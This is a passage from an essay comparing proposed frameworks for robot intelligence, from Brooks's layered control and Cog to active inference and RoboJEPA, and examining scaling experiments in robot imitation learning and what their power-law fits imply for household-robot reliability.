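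If someone stepped in front of Allen while the robot was heading for a doorway, the first layer moved it aside. The third layer needed no information about the person, because it later detected that the robot was off course and steered it back. A higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. On most of the robots, each message's effect lapsed after 0.08 seconds, so if the higher layer failed, the lower layers took over almost at once.

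A later robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty drinks cans from people's desks. Its behaviours sent no messages to one another. When its laser system found a can, it turned the robot until the arm faced the can. The arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke a beam of infrared light between the fingers. Herbert would therefore also take a can that someone handed to it, although nobody had planned for this. Another robot, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs without any central record of where its legs were.

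These robots coped with ordinary, changing rooms using tiny computers. The whole control program for Tom and Jerry, two toy cars that followed moving objects, fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. But a robot that relies only on what it can currently sense can't detect a room on the other side of a wall. To deal with this, Brooks's group built Toto, which could return to places out of sight. Toto assigned a small process to each landmark it recognised and linked the processes for neighbouring landmarks. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark's process along the links and guided the robot there. Toto therefore did have an internal map, though no single part of the program held all of it.

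Brooks's list of unsolved problems included how to make more than about a dozen behaviours work together and how to automate the writing of new ones. An adult human has far more than a dozen, and without the automation that learning offers, engineers would have to write each one by hand. His approach is also open to the charge of behaviourism, because a hand that closes when something breaks a beam is closer to stimulus and response than Shakey's planning was.

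### Cog

Brooks's next project was Cog, a robot with a humanoid upper body. In *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (1998), Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues argued that human intelligence results from development, social interaction, having a body and combining the senses. They thought including these in a robot would make the engineering easier. For example, a person putting a jug of milk in the fridge lets the arm swing like a pendulum, so the brain only has to guide a movement that physics mostly produces.

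Cog's arms worked on this principle. Each joint had its own oscillator, a small program that produced a rhythm and adjusted it to the forces at that joint. No program coordinated the two arms, and they normally moved independently. But when Cog held one end of a slinky in each hand, the spring transmitted each arm's pull to the other, and their rhythms synchronized. The same scheme let Cog turn a crank without any model of the crank or the arm.

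Cog learned in stages. It first learned how far to move its eyes to look at something, then reused that knowledge to learn to point at what it saw, which made pointing easier to learn. It also used its vision to learn to locate sounds. Things that make a noise often move, so when Cog saw movement and heard a sound, it could learn which direction such sounds came from.

In 1998 Brooks and colleagues described these skills as components they were beginning to combine. They still did not know how a robot could use learned skills in new contexts, which a robot butler would have to do most of the time. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had argued that the group should simulate Cog instead, because robotics was really a software problem. Brooks's group replied, in effect, that gravity and friction act on a real body automatically, while a simulation has to compute them. All work on Cog had stopped by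 2003, and the robot is now in MIT's museum.

Cog's failure to develop is only weak evidence against the idea behind it, because even a correct theory of development might have produced little on the computers of the time. A personal computer in 1998 executed about a billion instructions a second, a hundred-thousandth of what Moravec thought was needed to match a human brain.

### Robots that learn in stages

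Some researchers kept the part of Cog's programme that concerned childhood. Stefik and Price (2024), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, describe a toddler who sees his father at a closet with his arms full of parcels, runs over and opens the door. The child has to realise that his father wants to put the parcels inside and would drop some if he freed a hand. Children reach this point through a sequence of skills that depend on one another, whereas most AI researchers aim straight for adult abilities.

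Stefik and Price want robots to follow a similar sequence. A robot would start with some innate abilities and learn to perceive and handle objects. It would then learn to pursue goals in several steps, explore out of curiosity, imitate, play and eventually talk. To show what can go wrong when a program skips these stages, they cite one that captioned a photograph of a bronze statue as a man riding a horse down a street. Newer programs usually recognize such details without going through these stages, so the example is less persuasive than it was.

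Stefik and Price acknowledge that the abilities of developmental AIs "do not surpass those of pre-toddler children", and that the approach has not yet scaled to adult-level competencies. The gaps include gestures, speech, reading and writing. A robot that can't read, for example, can't learn to cook from a recipe. Stefik and Price's companion paper, *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* (2023), suggests that projects in developmental robotics stop too soon. That may be true, but supporters of any unsuccessful method could make the same claim.

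A better test is whether skills learned early make later ones easier to learn. Cog's pointing is a small example of this. Physical Intelligence's experiment with Holson's chores is a larger one, though its robot never went through anything like infancy. *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs* shares the mainstream view that robust competence takes enormous amounts of data, but proposes that the robot gather the data by sensing and acting for itself. Developmental robotics is therefore less of an alternative to scaling than it first appears.

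### Enactivism

Enactivism, which grew out of the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela in the 1970s, departs further from ordinary AI. On this view, cognition is how a system keeps itself going, and what matters to the system depends on what it needs. For example, sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium has to eat. In 2007 Vernon and Furlong, in *Philosophical Foundations of AI*, worked out what this means for engineers:

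- A robot has to learn from its own interactions, so it can learn only as fast as those interactions happen. A robot that tries to grasp something every ten seconds gets 8,640 attempts a day, however fast its chips are.
- Engineers can't skip the robot's development by installing advanced skills.
- The body is part of the robot's cognition, so its shape can't be an afterthought. Ideally the body should also be able to change as a result of the robot's own activity.
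- Engineers have to find a starting design that can develop in this way, which Vernon and Furlong consider one of the hardest problems.

RobotCub, the European project that supported their paper, built iCub, a humanoid the size of a small child, with 53 motorised joints. In 2010 an iCub learned to hit the centre of an archery target after eight shots. But researchers had already taught it to hold the bow and release the arrow, and it didn't go on to develop as a child would. Its body also couldn't grow or rebuild itself.

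The rule against skipping development looks wrong as a claim about performance. Once one robot has learned to grasp, engineers can copy its connection strengths into a thousand robots with the same body, and all of them will be able to do it. Physical Intelligence's robots also learned from recordings of people steering other robots. An enactivist could reply that a copied skill means nothing to a robot that has no history of its own and nothing at stake. That may be true, but like Searle's argument, it is no reason to expect the robot to grasp less well.

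Bonsignorio (2023), in *Novel methods in embodied and enactive AI and cognition*, calls for a "radically new" approach based on reverse-engineering animal intelligence. He acknowledges that it is still unclear how this approach would anchor compact, symbol-like representations in the continuous flow of sensation and movement. For example, a robot butler's sensors register slightly different pressures every time it picks up a mug, but it needs a stable representation of the mug to plan breakfast. He also claims that deep learning algorithms cannot infer high-level representations, but the network that learned the Othello board from lists of moves is a counterexample.

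### Hawkins's theories of the cortex

Hawkins wants to copy the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of a mammal's brain. The sheet looks much the same everywhere, whether a region handles sight, touch or language, and in blind people the regions that normally handle sight take on other work. He infers that the whole sheet runs one learning algorithm. In his memory-prediction theory of 2004, each region stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next, as a listener does when a familiar tune begins. If a prediction fails, the region passes the unexpected pattern up to a higher region, which may be able to interpret it.

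Numenta, a company he founded to develop the theory, used it in software that spots anomalies in streams of data, such as the load on a computer server. In 2015 the software came first in an anomaly-detection benchmark that Numenta had designed. The result showed that the software could learn sequences, but had little to do with robots.

Hawkins later added what he calls the Thousand Brains theory. He estimates that the human neocortex consists of about 150,000 columns, each a small patch of tissue running through the thickness of the sheet. In his view, every column that senses an object learns a model of the whole object, not just of one feature. Suppose a robot touches a mug in the dark:

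1. One fingertip feels a smooth, curved rim. Its module, the software counterpart of a column, lists the objects and positions that fit, including a mug and a bowl.
2. The finger moves five centimetres down the outside. For each possibility, the module predicts what the finger should feel there.
3. The finger meets a handle. The module drops the bowl from its list.
4. The modules for the other fingers have lists of their own. The modules vote, and the mug wins sooner than it would with one finger.

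*The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first software to work this way, as a simple first-generation implementation. Monty learns an object by storing what it senses at each location, which takes far fewer arithmetic operations than training a neural network by back-propagation. In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Monty also compared well with a vision transformer, a standard kind of neural network for images, in the computation needed to recognise an object. It did better still when it could move its sensor around the object instead of seeing only one side.

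The tests covered only the perception of three-dimensional objects. Monty did not have to pour from the mug, or work out that someone had left it there for washing. Hawkins's focus on the neocortex could also be a mistake for robots. The cerebellum, which is outside the neocortex, contains most of the brain's neurons, and people with damage to it move clumsily.

Hawkins rejects back-propagation, but scale is central to his theory. He thinks human intelligence came largely from making more copies of the same column. If he is right, nobody could judge the design from a program with a few modules, because the design's abilities would appear only with many more modules.

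### Active inference

Active inference also treats the brain as a predictor, but it uses a single mathematical quantity for both perception and action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it from his free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to avoid surprising observations. In this theory, surprise is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is the probability the agent's own model gives to observation *o*, so less likely observations are more surprising.

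Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, because the agent would have to consider every hidden state of the world that could have produced the observation. Instead, it reduces a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, the variational free energy. For a list of possible hidden states *z*, the relation is

−ln *p*(*o*) ≤ Σ *q*(*z*) ln [*q*(*z*) / *p*(*o*, *z*)]

The sum runs over all the states in the list, *q*(*z*) is how strongly the agent currently believes in state *z*, and *p*(*o*, *z*) is the probability, under its model, of state *z* and the observation *o* occurring together.

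Suppose a robot lifts a closed flask that it thinks is equally likely to be full or empty. According to its model, a full flask feels heavy 90% of the time and an empty one 10% of the time. The flask feels heavy. If the robot still believes the chances are even, the free energy is about 1.20. If it raises its belief that the flask is full to 90%, the free energy falls to 0.69. That equals the surprise, so no other belief could reduce it further. Ordinary probability theory also gives 90%.

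The robot can act to influence what it observes next, since changing its beliefs can't make a past observation less surprising. Engineers give it a goal by making it expect the outcome they want, such as seeing the flask on a shelf. It then chooses movements with low *expected* free energy. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) explains that part of this quantity measures how much information the robot would gain. The robot might therefore shake the flask before pouring from it, which looks like curiosity.

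Critics have objected that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston replies that an animal expects to be fed, so it would soon find the room very surprising. This answers the objection, but it also shows that the agent's behavior depends heavily on its built-in expectations. An engineer building a robot butler would still have to work out what those expectations should be, because the formula doesn't supply them.

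Active inference can also require an impractical amount of computation. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) points out that the conventional method has to calculate the expected free energy of every possible sequence of actions. With ten possible movements at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. The paper's system therefore compresses sequences of movements into abstract actions and predicts the slower changes each would bring about, which made it practical to run on a real robot.

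The robot tasks so far have been modest. In *Bidirectional Tutoring for Developmental Motor Learning in Robots* (2026), an experimenter moved a red cylinder to a random position on a table, and a humanoid called Torobo reached for it, lifted it and put it back where it had started. A human tutor could intervene while the robot moved, and the robot adjusted in response. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) mentions earlier work in which a seven-jointed arm adapted when its dynamics changed or a person interfered with it.

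The same paper notes that in a simple enough world, where effects are proportional to causes and errors follow a bell curve, minimising free energy leads to a form of control that engineers already use. In such cases, active inference explains a known method instead of giving the robot a new ability. In harder cases, people building active inference robots use neural networks that learn from data. Active inference changes the networks' objective, but I know of no household chore that robots can do with it and couldn't do with other methods.

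### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in 2022 that machines should learn to predict the world in an abstract form. A network that predicts the next frame of a video has to predict how every leaf outside the kitchen window will move, even though the leaves don't matter to a robot washing a cup. In LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns each frame into a set of numbers called features. A second network predicts the features of the next frame, so it doesn't have to predict detail that the encoder left out.

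If the encoder gave the same features for every picture, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so engineers have to prevent this.

A network that predicts features is one kind of world model, but researchers don't agree on what else counts as one. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip company Nvidia uses the term for systems that generate video, while other researchers require the predictions to depend on the robot's actions. The paper also cites an argument that any agent able to generalise to tasks with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings. If that is right, a robot that has learned by imitation and copes well with new chores already has a world model. LeCun's proposal would then be a way to train such a model directly.

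### RoboJEPA

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Meta that appeared in October, is the largest test of the idea on robots. The researchers used an encoder already trained on video and left it unchanged, which also stops its features from becoming useless. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters to work out how the features would change after a robot moved. The data came from 12 kinds of robot and included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, or about nine months of one robot working nonstop.

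To give the robot a task, someone shows it a picture of the result. It then plans like this:

1. The encoder turns the current camera images and the goal picture into features.
2. The program draws many random sequences of movements.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out what the features would be at the end.
4. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, draws new ones similar to them and repeats the process.
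5. The robot carries out the first movement of the best sequence, looks again and makes a new plan.

This design addresses Hawkins's complaint more directly than robots that imitate people do. It chooses every movement by predicting the result, so researchers don't have to look inside it to find out whether its predictions affect its behaviour.

Zholus and colleagues measured how far the predicted features were from the real ones in scenes that the models had not seen in training. The error *L* fell with the amount of training computation *C* according to

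*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* *C*^(α − γ ln *C*)

*E* is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and *A*, α and γ are constants fitted to the data. The exponent changes as *C* grows, whereas in an ordinary power law it is constant. Zholus and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the errors of the two larger models. For recordings from a real robot, its predictions were off by 0.0006 on average, compared with 0.0020 for an ordinary power law.

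The fitted formula also implies a limit to the improvement. On the real recordings, it gives an error of about 0.29 after 10²⁰ operations of training and 0.23 after 10²². But *E* is about 0.22, so even unlimited computation would reduce the error only slightly more. Zholus and colleagues conclude that a larger network alone won't be enough and that further progress will probably need more varied data. A robot company whose model predicts in an abstract space therefore still has to collect data.

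In a simulated kitchen, new abilities appeared in a sensible order as training increased. Models could move the hand to a given position after about 10²⁰ operations, and do so while holding something after about 3 × 10²⁰. Reaching around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²². No model could push an object towards a target until about 10²², even though the test only required the object to move in the right direction.

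The results on a real arm were mixed. The largest RoboJEPA model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and put it in the right place in 27%. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which Zholus and colleagues ran for reference, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53%. The comparison is unfair because π0.5 received written instructions instead of a picture, and its training data contained few examples described with words like "lift". Still, RoboJEPA was clearly worse at picking up and placing objects, the hardest of the three tasks.

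RoboJEPA is also a sense, model, plan, act robot of the kind Brooks criticised. Its largest model needs several seconds to make a plan of several steps, even on a cluster of chips. That is fast enough for moving a block on a table, but if the robot were helping someone carry a coffee table, the person might stumble before it finished planning. RoboJEPA also doesn't test all of LeCun's proposal, which includes planning at several levels of abstraction and machines with motives of their own. It plans at one level, towards a picture that someone else has chosen, whereas a robot told to make dinner should decide to make soup before it decides how to hold the ladle.

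### Whether a new framework and scaling are rivals

RoboJEPA shows that a new design may need scale before anyone can judge it. If Zholus and colleagues had stopped at 10²¹ operations, they would have found that their robots could not push an object at all, and might have blamed the design. Cog, Monty and the robots that use active inference have had no comparable test. Their modest results don't show that the ideas are wrong, but they also give no reason to believe the ideas would work at a larger scale.

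The same study shows that scaling can depend on good design. At first, larger models were not reliably better at reaching around an obstacle, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. The models had trained by predicting only two steps ahead from their own predictions, but the task required predicting further ahead. When Zholus and colleagues trained them on ten steps, with sharper pictures, performance rose steadily with computation. The change also lowered the error that, according to the formula, no amount of computation can remove. An earlier version of the encoder had also failed to produce predictable scaling.

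These were design changes within machine learning, and supporters of scaling make such changes all the time. A critic who wants robots to predict the results of their actions is therefore asking for something engineers can build and then scale. Deutsch disagrees more sharply with scaling. He thinks we still need a new idea about creativity and that generalising from data won't supply it. Enactivists also disagree with scaling at a basic level, because they deny that a program could have a mind apart from the body it developed in.

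### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it holds to be missing | What was built | Best result | What it rejects or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks's layered control | Constant contact with the world in place of a detailed model of it | Allen, Herbert, Genghis, Toto | Herbert collected drinks cans in ordinary offices | Accepts computation but rejects central planning; engineers wrote the behaviours by hand |
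| Cog | Development, social contact, a body and combined senses | A humanoid from the waist up | Learned to point at what it saw by reusing what it knew about moving its eyes | Changes what is learned and in what order |
| Developmental robotics | A sequence of skills that build on one another | Various research robots | Abilities no better than those of a child who can't yet walk well | Changes what is learned, and has the robot gather its own data |
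| Enactivism | A body and history of the robot's own, with something at stake | iCub, which meets only some of the requirements | An iCub learned to aim a bow in eight shots | Rejects the idea that computation is enough, and learning from other robots' data |
| Thousand Brains theory | Many models of each object, learned by moving sensors over it | Monty | Recognised objects with less computation than a standard network | Accepts computation and learning but rejects back-propagation |
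| Active inference | One quantity that guides both perception and action | Controllers for robot arms and a humanoid | Torobo found, lifted and replaced a cylinder that someone had moved | Only changes what is learned |
| LeCun's world models | Prediction of the world in an abstract form | RoboJEPA | Grasped an object in 67% of attempts, but placed one correctly in only 27% | Only changes what is learned |
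| Deutsch's proposal | The ability to create explanations | Nothing yet | None | Accepts computation but rejects learning by generalising from data |

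## Experiments on scaling robot learning

Researchers have tested few of the new frameworks at scale, so most of what they know about scaling comes from robots that learn by imitating people. Since 2024, several groups have trained such robots on larger and larger collections of recordings and measured how much each increase helped.

### From a demonstration to a motor command

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a robot foundation model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The company trained it on over 100,000 hours of recordings, or more than eleven years of nonstop activity, in these stages:

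1. People did tasks in homes, shops, factories and offices while holding a gripper with a camera on it. The gripper resembles a robot's hand, so its path through the air can stand in for a robot's, and nobody needs a robot to make the recording.
2. A program cut the recordings into clips of equal length. Another AI model then described what had changed in each clip, for example that a cup had moved from the table to a shelf. Labelling everything took about two weeks.
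3. Xiaomi started with a network that had already learned from pictures and text. Given a camera image and the description of a clip, the network predicted the next short series of movements, and the training program adjusted its connections to bring the prediction closer to what the person had done. This stage is called pre-training.
4. The network then trained on about 10,000 more hours, mostly recorded on robots, with instructions like those a person would give. This post-training taught it to control a robot's arm and to follow requests.
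5. To teach the robot a chore outside this data, people record demonstrations of that chore and train the network a little more, which is called fine-tuning.

Predicting a movement is hard because people do the same thing in different ways. If half of them reach round the left side of a vase and half round the right, a network that predicted the average would send the robot's arm into the vase. Xiaomi avoids this with flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into one plausible movement.

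Suppose a person moved the gripper 10 centimetres to the right, and the program draws a random starting value of 2. During training, the program blends the two, so an equal mix gives 6, and the network learns to predict the change from the random value to the recorded one, which is +8. When the robot is working, it has no recording and starts from a random value alone. If that value is again 2, the network predicts a change of +8, and the program adds a fifth of that change to reach 3.6. After four more such steps, it arrives at 10. A different random start might have produced a path round the other side of the vase. The real output covers the hand's position and tilt and the gripper's opening over many successive moments, and the robot's controller calculates how the motors must turn to follow it.

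### How a scaling experiment is run

In a scaling experiment, researchers change the amount of one ingredient, keep everything else the same and measure how well the robot does. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu et al., 2024) reports such experiments on two tasks. In one, a robot arm picked up a capped bottle, tipped it over a mug as if to pour, and put it down on a coaster. In the other, it put a computer mouse on a mouse pad.

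Researchers recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with different objects in each. They then trained separate networks on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of the places, and repeated this with a half, a quarter and smaller fractions of the demonstrations. Each larger set contained the smaller ones, and the learning method stayed the same. They tested every network in eight new places, with objects that were not in the training data.

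A tester gave each step of the task up to three points. For pouring, the robot got three if the mouth of the bottle was completely inside the mug, two if it was just above the rim, one if it was outside, and none if the robot never went near the mug. The final score was the share of the available points that the robot earned. To keep testers from favouring the network with the most data, the researchers picked at random which network would control each attempt, and they put the arm and the objects in the same starting positions for every network.

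Scores like this can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, but they make robots look better than success rates do. After training in 32 places, the bottle robot scored 0.92 out of 1 but succeeded in 85% of attempts.

The gap between the score and a perfect 1 shrank roughly as a power law as the number of places and objects grew. More demonstrations in the same place with the same objects soon stopped helping, and about 50 per place were enough. Lin and colleagues then used this approach for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in an afternoon, and the robots succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. However, each network could do only one task, so the experiment shows how a skill generalizes to new places but not how a robot acquires new skills.

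### Which data helps

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, studied training on many tasks at once. Some of them work for the robot maker AgiBot, and they used a collection of over a million demonstrations recorded on one of its robots. They made three pre-training sets, each a tenth the size of the full collection. The first covered only a tenth of the scenes, the second covered only the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the planned tests, and the third included a tenth of the demonstrations from every task.

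After the same fine-tuning on four test chores, including making a sandwich and folding a pair of shorts, the robots scored 0.33, 0.36 and 0.46. The robot trained on the most varied set scored highest, even though that set contained fewer recordings of the skills the tests required. If the network only stored a movement for each situation, a set with more of the relevant movements should have been more useful.

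Some kinds of variety in training data make robots perform worse. People work at different speeds, so the same camera image may be paired with a short movement in one recording and a long one in another. When Shi and colleagues corrected for these differences in speed, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.53. Without the correction, they needed two and a half times as much pre-training data to get the same improvement.

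Variety of robots also mattered less than roboticists usually assume. A network trained only on data from AgiBot's robot adapted to a different two-armed robot slightly better than one trained on data from 22 kinds of robot, with average scores of 0.43 and 0.38. The two datasets also differed in quality, so this doesn't show that variety is useless. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated bodies with two, four or six legs, and it worked on real robots without further training. Perhaps variety matters more for walking, since two very different arms can move a gripper along the same path, but a walking controller has to account for how the legs are built.

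Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied whole-body movement in *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*. They trained a 1.3-metre robot, the Unitree G1, by reinforcement learning in simulation, rewarding it for following recorded human movements adapted to its proportions. The recordings totalled 102 million frames, or about 570 hours.

Zeng and colleagues trained the robot on five sets of recordings, each containing the smaller ones. The three smallest sets came from a single collection. The third was three times the size of the first but contained almost no new kinds of movement, and it improved the robot only marginally. The two largest sets added recordings from other collections, which hardly helped with new movements from the first collection but helped a great deal with movements from sources not used in training. For example, they write that a robot trained only on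 walking is unlikely to manage a cartwheel, but training it on cartwheels will probably not improve its walking.

A robot that learns by practice can also get more data by practicing more. Zeng and colleagues got the best results by increasing both the number of simulated robots and the length of each practice run. Increasing only one did not help consistently. Their best controller followed 97% to 98% of the test movements, but somebody still had to supply those movements, whereas a robot butler also has to decide which movement the situation calls for.

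### Whether lower error makes a better robot

The easiest way to measure progress is to set some recordings aside and check how closely the network predicts the movements in them. This doesn't require a robot, but it is useful only if a network with a lower error also controls a robot better.

Xiaomi tested this by pre-training copies of its model on about 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data. Error on recordings set aside for testing fell with each increase. Xiaomi then gave every copy the same post-training and tested it on four chores, including putting shoes away and tidying a sofa. The chores had appeared in the post-training data, but the places and objects were new. A model with no pre-training on movement succeeded in 26% of attempts, compared with 53% after 2,500 hours of pre-training, 69% after 10,000 and 75% after 20,000. So lower error did translate into better performance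 on real robots, though the company was testing its own model and its controlled comparison stopped at 20,000 hours, well short of 100,000.

*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a 2025 post by the American robotics company Generalist, claims the same result on a larger scale. Generalist says it pre-trained on up to 270,000 hours of recordings. It reports that with more pre-training, error on new recordings fell as a power law and real robots succeeded more often in blind comparisons. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself.

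Lin and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning the part of a network that processes images: adjusting all of its connections, or training only a small set of added parameters. The second method gave a lower error on recordings, 0.0049 compared with 0.0060, but the robot scored only 0.72 compared with 0.90. One likely reason is that the error is an average over every moment of a recording, so a centimetre's mistake in mid-air counts as much as one at the rim of the mug. Error on recordings therefore seems a fair guide to performance when the training method stays the same, but a poor guide for choosing between methods.

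Larger networks usually help too, but less reliably than better data. Xiaomi's models had about 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters and succeeded in 61%, 75% and 79% of attempts. According to Generalist, its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in pre-training, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. It also matters which part of the system is enlarged. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the part of their network that generates movements, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.90 and then fell to 0.83, but a larger network for processing images did help.

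### How accuracy raises the cost

The benefit of more data depends on how exact the task is. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between them from 4 to 10 millimetres. For each clearance they trained networks on different numbers of demonstrations, using the same learning method throughout, and found that the failure rate followed a power law:

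failure rate = *a* × *N*^(−α)

*N* is the number of demonstrations, *a* is a constant, and the exponent α measures how quickly failures fall as *N* grows. The exponent was 0.72 at a clearance of 10 millimetres, 0.49 at 6 and 0.19 at 4, so extra demonstrations helped much less when the fit was tight. For stacking slender blocks with a base 8 millimetres wide, α was 0.06.

They also worked out how many demonstrations the robot would need to reach a fixed success rate at each clearance *P*. The formula that fitted best was

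log *N* = *m* / (*P* − *c*) + *n*

where *m* and *n* are constants and *c* is a limit that the robot can't reach with any amount of data. Each time an engineer halves the remaining distance to the limit, the first term on the right doubles. If the first halving takes 10 times as much data, the second takes another 100 times as much and the third another 10,000 times.

The limit depends on the robot's cameras and the demonstrations it learns from. It was 2.35 millimetres for the standard robot, 3.85 when Xu and colleagues removed the camera on its wrist, and 1.27 when they changed the demonstrations. The program that produced the original demonstrations stopped at the hole and realigned the peg before pushing, so almost identical pictures could be paired with different movements. The new demonstrations came from a program that pushed the peg straight in. It succeeded only about half the time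 at 5 millimetres, compared with 98% for the original program, but the researchers discarded its failures, and the remaining demonstrations were easier to learn from.

These limits are estimates, because all of them lie below the tightest clearance tested and some of the values of *N* behind them come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The experiments also took place only in simulation. Still, they show that a robot can stop benefiting from data for reasons unrelated to its framework of intelligence, and that a wrist camera or a clearer demonstration can help.

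### What a power law implies

Under the same formula, *N* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/α) to halve the failure rate. If α is 0.3, that is about 10 times as much data.

A household robot would need to cut its failure rate by more than half. A robot that puts away dishes with 80% success fails with ten in a load of 50. At 99.9%, it would fail with one dish in every twenty loads. That improvement reduces the failure rate from 20% to 0.1%, a factor of 200. If the failure rate is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.3, the robot would need 200^(1/0.3), or about 50 million, times as much data.

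The table repeats both calculations using exponents from the experiments. Shi et al. and Lin et al. measured the gap to a perfect score rather than the failure rate, so their rows are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Experiment | What *N* counts | α | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it 200-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Any data | 0.3 | 10 times | 50 million times |
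| Xu and colleagues, peg with 10 mm clearance | Demonstrations | 0.72 | 2.6 times | 1,600 times |
| Xu and colleagues, peg with 4 mm clearance | Demonstrations | 0.19 | 38 times | 1.3 trillion times |
| Xu and colleagues, most slender blocks | Demonstrations | 0.06 | 100,000 times | 2 × 10³⁸ times |
| Lin and colleagues, computer mouse | Places, each with its own objects | about 0.5 | 4 times | 40,000 times |
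| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, four chores | Hours of pre-training | about 0.3 | 10 times | 50 million times |
| Shi and colleagues, four chores | Pre-training demonstrations | 0.08 | 5,800 times | 6 × 10²⁸ times |

The exponent for Xiaomi comes from its failure rate, which fell from 47% to 25% when the data grew eightfold. At that rate, going from 75% to 99.9% success would take about two trillion hours of recordings, or 250 hours from every person alive. The exponent for Lin and colleagues comes from their untested prediction that a score of 0.99 with the computer mouse would take data from 1,191 places, compared with the 32 they used.

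### Why such long extrapolations are unsafe

The results in the last column are too sensitive to the exponent to be treated as forecasts. If α is 0.35 instead of 0.3, the 50 million becomes about 4 million, and few of these experiments were precise enough to distinguish those two exponents. Shi and colleagues fitted their curve to four points, with scores of 0.28, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.58. The first is for a robot with no pre-training. Because a power law cannot include a point at zero, they plotted that robot by the amount of its fine-tuning data. Without that point, α is about 0.10, and halving the gap takes about 1,000 times as much data instead of 5,800 times.

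A pure power law might also be the wrong formula, because in it the error approaches zero as data grows. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that some error may remain however much data they collect, but they left out a term for it because six data points were too few to estimate one. RoboJEPA included such a term, which accounted for most of the remaining error on real recordings. If a robot fails 1% of its attempts because its gripper can't hold wet plates, no amount of recordings will raise its success rate to 99.9%.

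Another problem is that *N* gives every demonstration equal weight. The experiments with humanoids and mouse pads show that new demonstrations remain as useful as earlier ones only while they add variety. The ten-thousandth kitchen will probably resemble many of the others, so engineers would need to look for unusual ones.

Although these problems could make the estimates too optimistic, changes of method can make them far too pessimistic. In April 2026 Generalist announced GEN-1, a successor to GEN-0, and claimed that it raised the average success rate from 64% to 99%. These figures match the averages for the three tasks that the company reported separately: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. A version with no pre-training averaged 19%.

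Pre-training data had less than doubled, to just over half a million hours. With α at 0.3, twice the data would have cut failures from 36% to about 29%, and reaching 1% would have taken about 150,000 times as much data. If Generalist's figures are right, most of the improvement must have come from sources other than the additional data. The company lists more computation, better pre-training, reinforcement learning, human guidance and changes to how the model runs. The result therefore supports learning-based AI more than it supports scaling alone. It also shows that a scaling curve measured with one method can soon stop applying when the method changes.

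The figures come from the company selling the product, which admits that some other tasks did not reach 99%. It also reports that the robot folded 200 boxes in a row without help. Even if that run was typical, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, because a robot that fails that often still has about a 5% chance of folding 200 boxes without a failure. Showing 99.9% reliability with the same confidence would take about 3,000 boxes in a row without a failure.

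### New chores

Most of these curves show how well a robot does familiar chores in unfamiliar rooms. An adult can also do unfamiliar chores. Robots do worse on these, but they are improving. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 80% of short tasks and 57% of longer tasks of the kinds it had trained on. It succeeded in 32% of longer tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, compared with 15% for the best earlier model.

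The company also tested four new chores on real robots, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer. With 36 hours of demonstrations in total, the robot succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 trained on the same data. There were only ten attempts per chore, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the extra pre-training helped. A family would still need to give about ten hours of demonstrations to teach the robot to refill the printer.

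Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* claims to have cut this to a single demonstration. GEN-1.5, which the company announced in August 2026, takes the demonstration as part of its input, without any change to its connection strengths. IoT Tech News reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, which the company describes as "simple and short-horizon". If outside researchers can reproduce this result, it will be better evidence for scaling than another measurement of towel folding improving with scale, because learning a new task immediately from an example is closer to what Park's butler has to do, although the butler has only a recipe.

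These curves measure error only on tasks that researchers chose, so they cannot show that improvement will continue to human level. Deutsch expects robots to fail when nothing in their training applies, so steady improvement on familiar chores is not evidence against him. If improvement stalled, that would not prove him right either, because the robot might lack a sensor it needs, such as a camera. A better test would be to pre-train models on increasing amounts of data, choose the chores only afterwards, and see whether the models trained on more data need fewer demonstrations to learn them.

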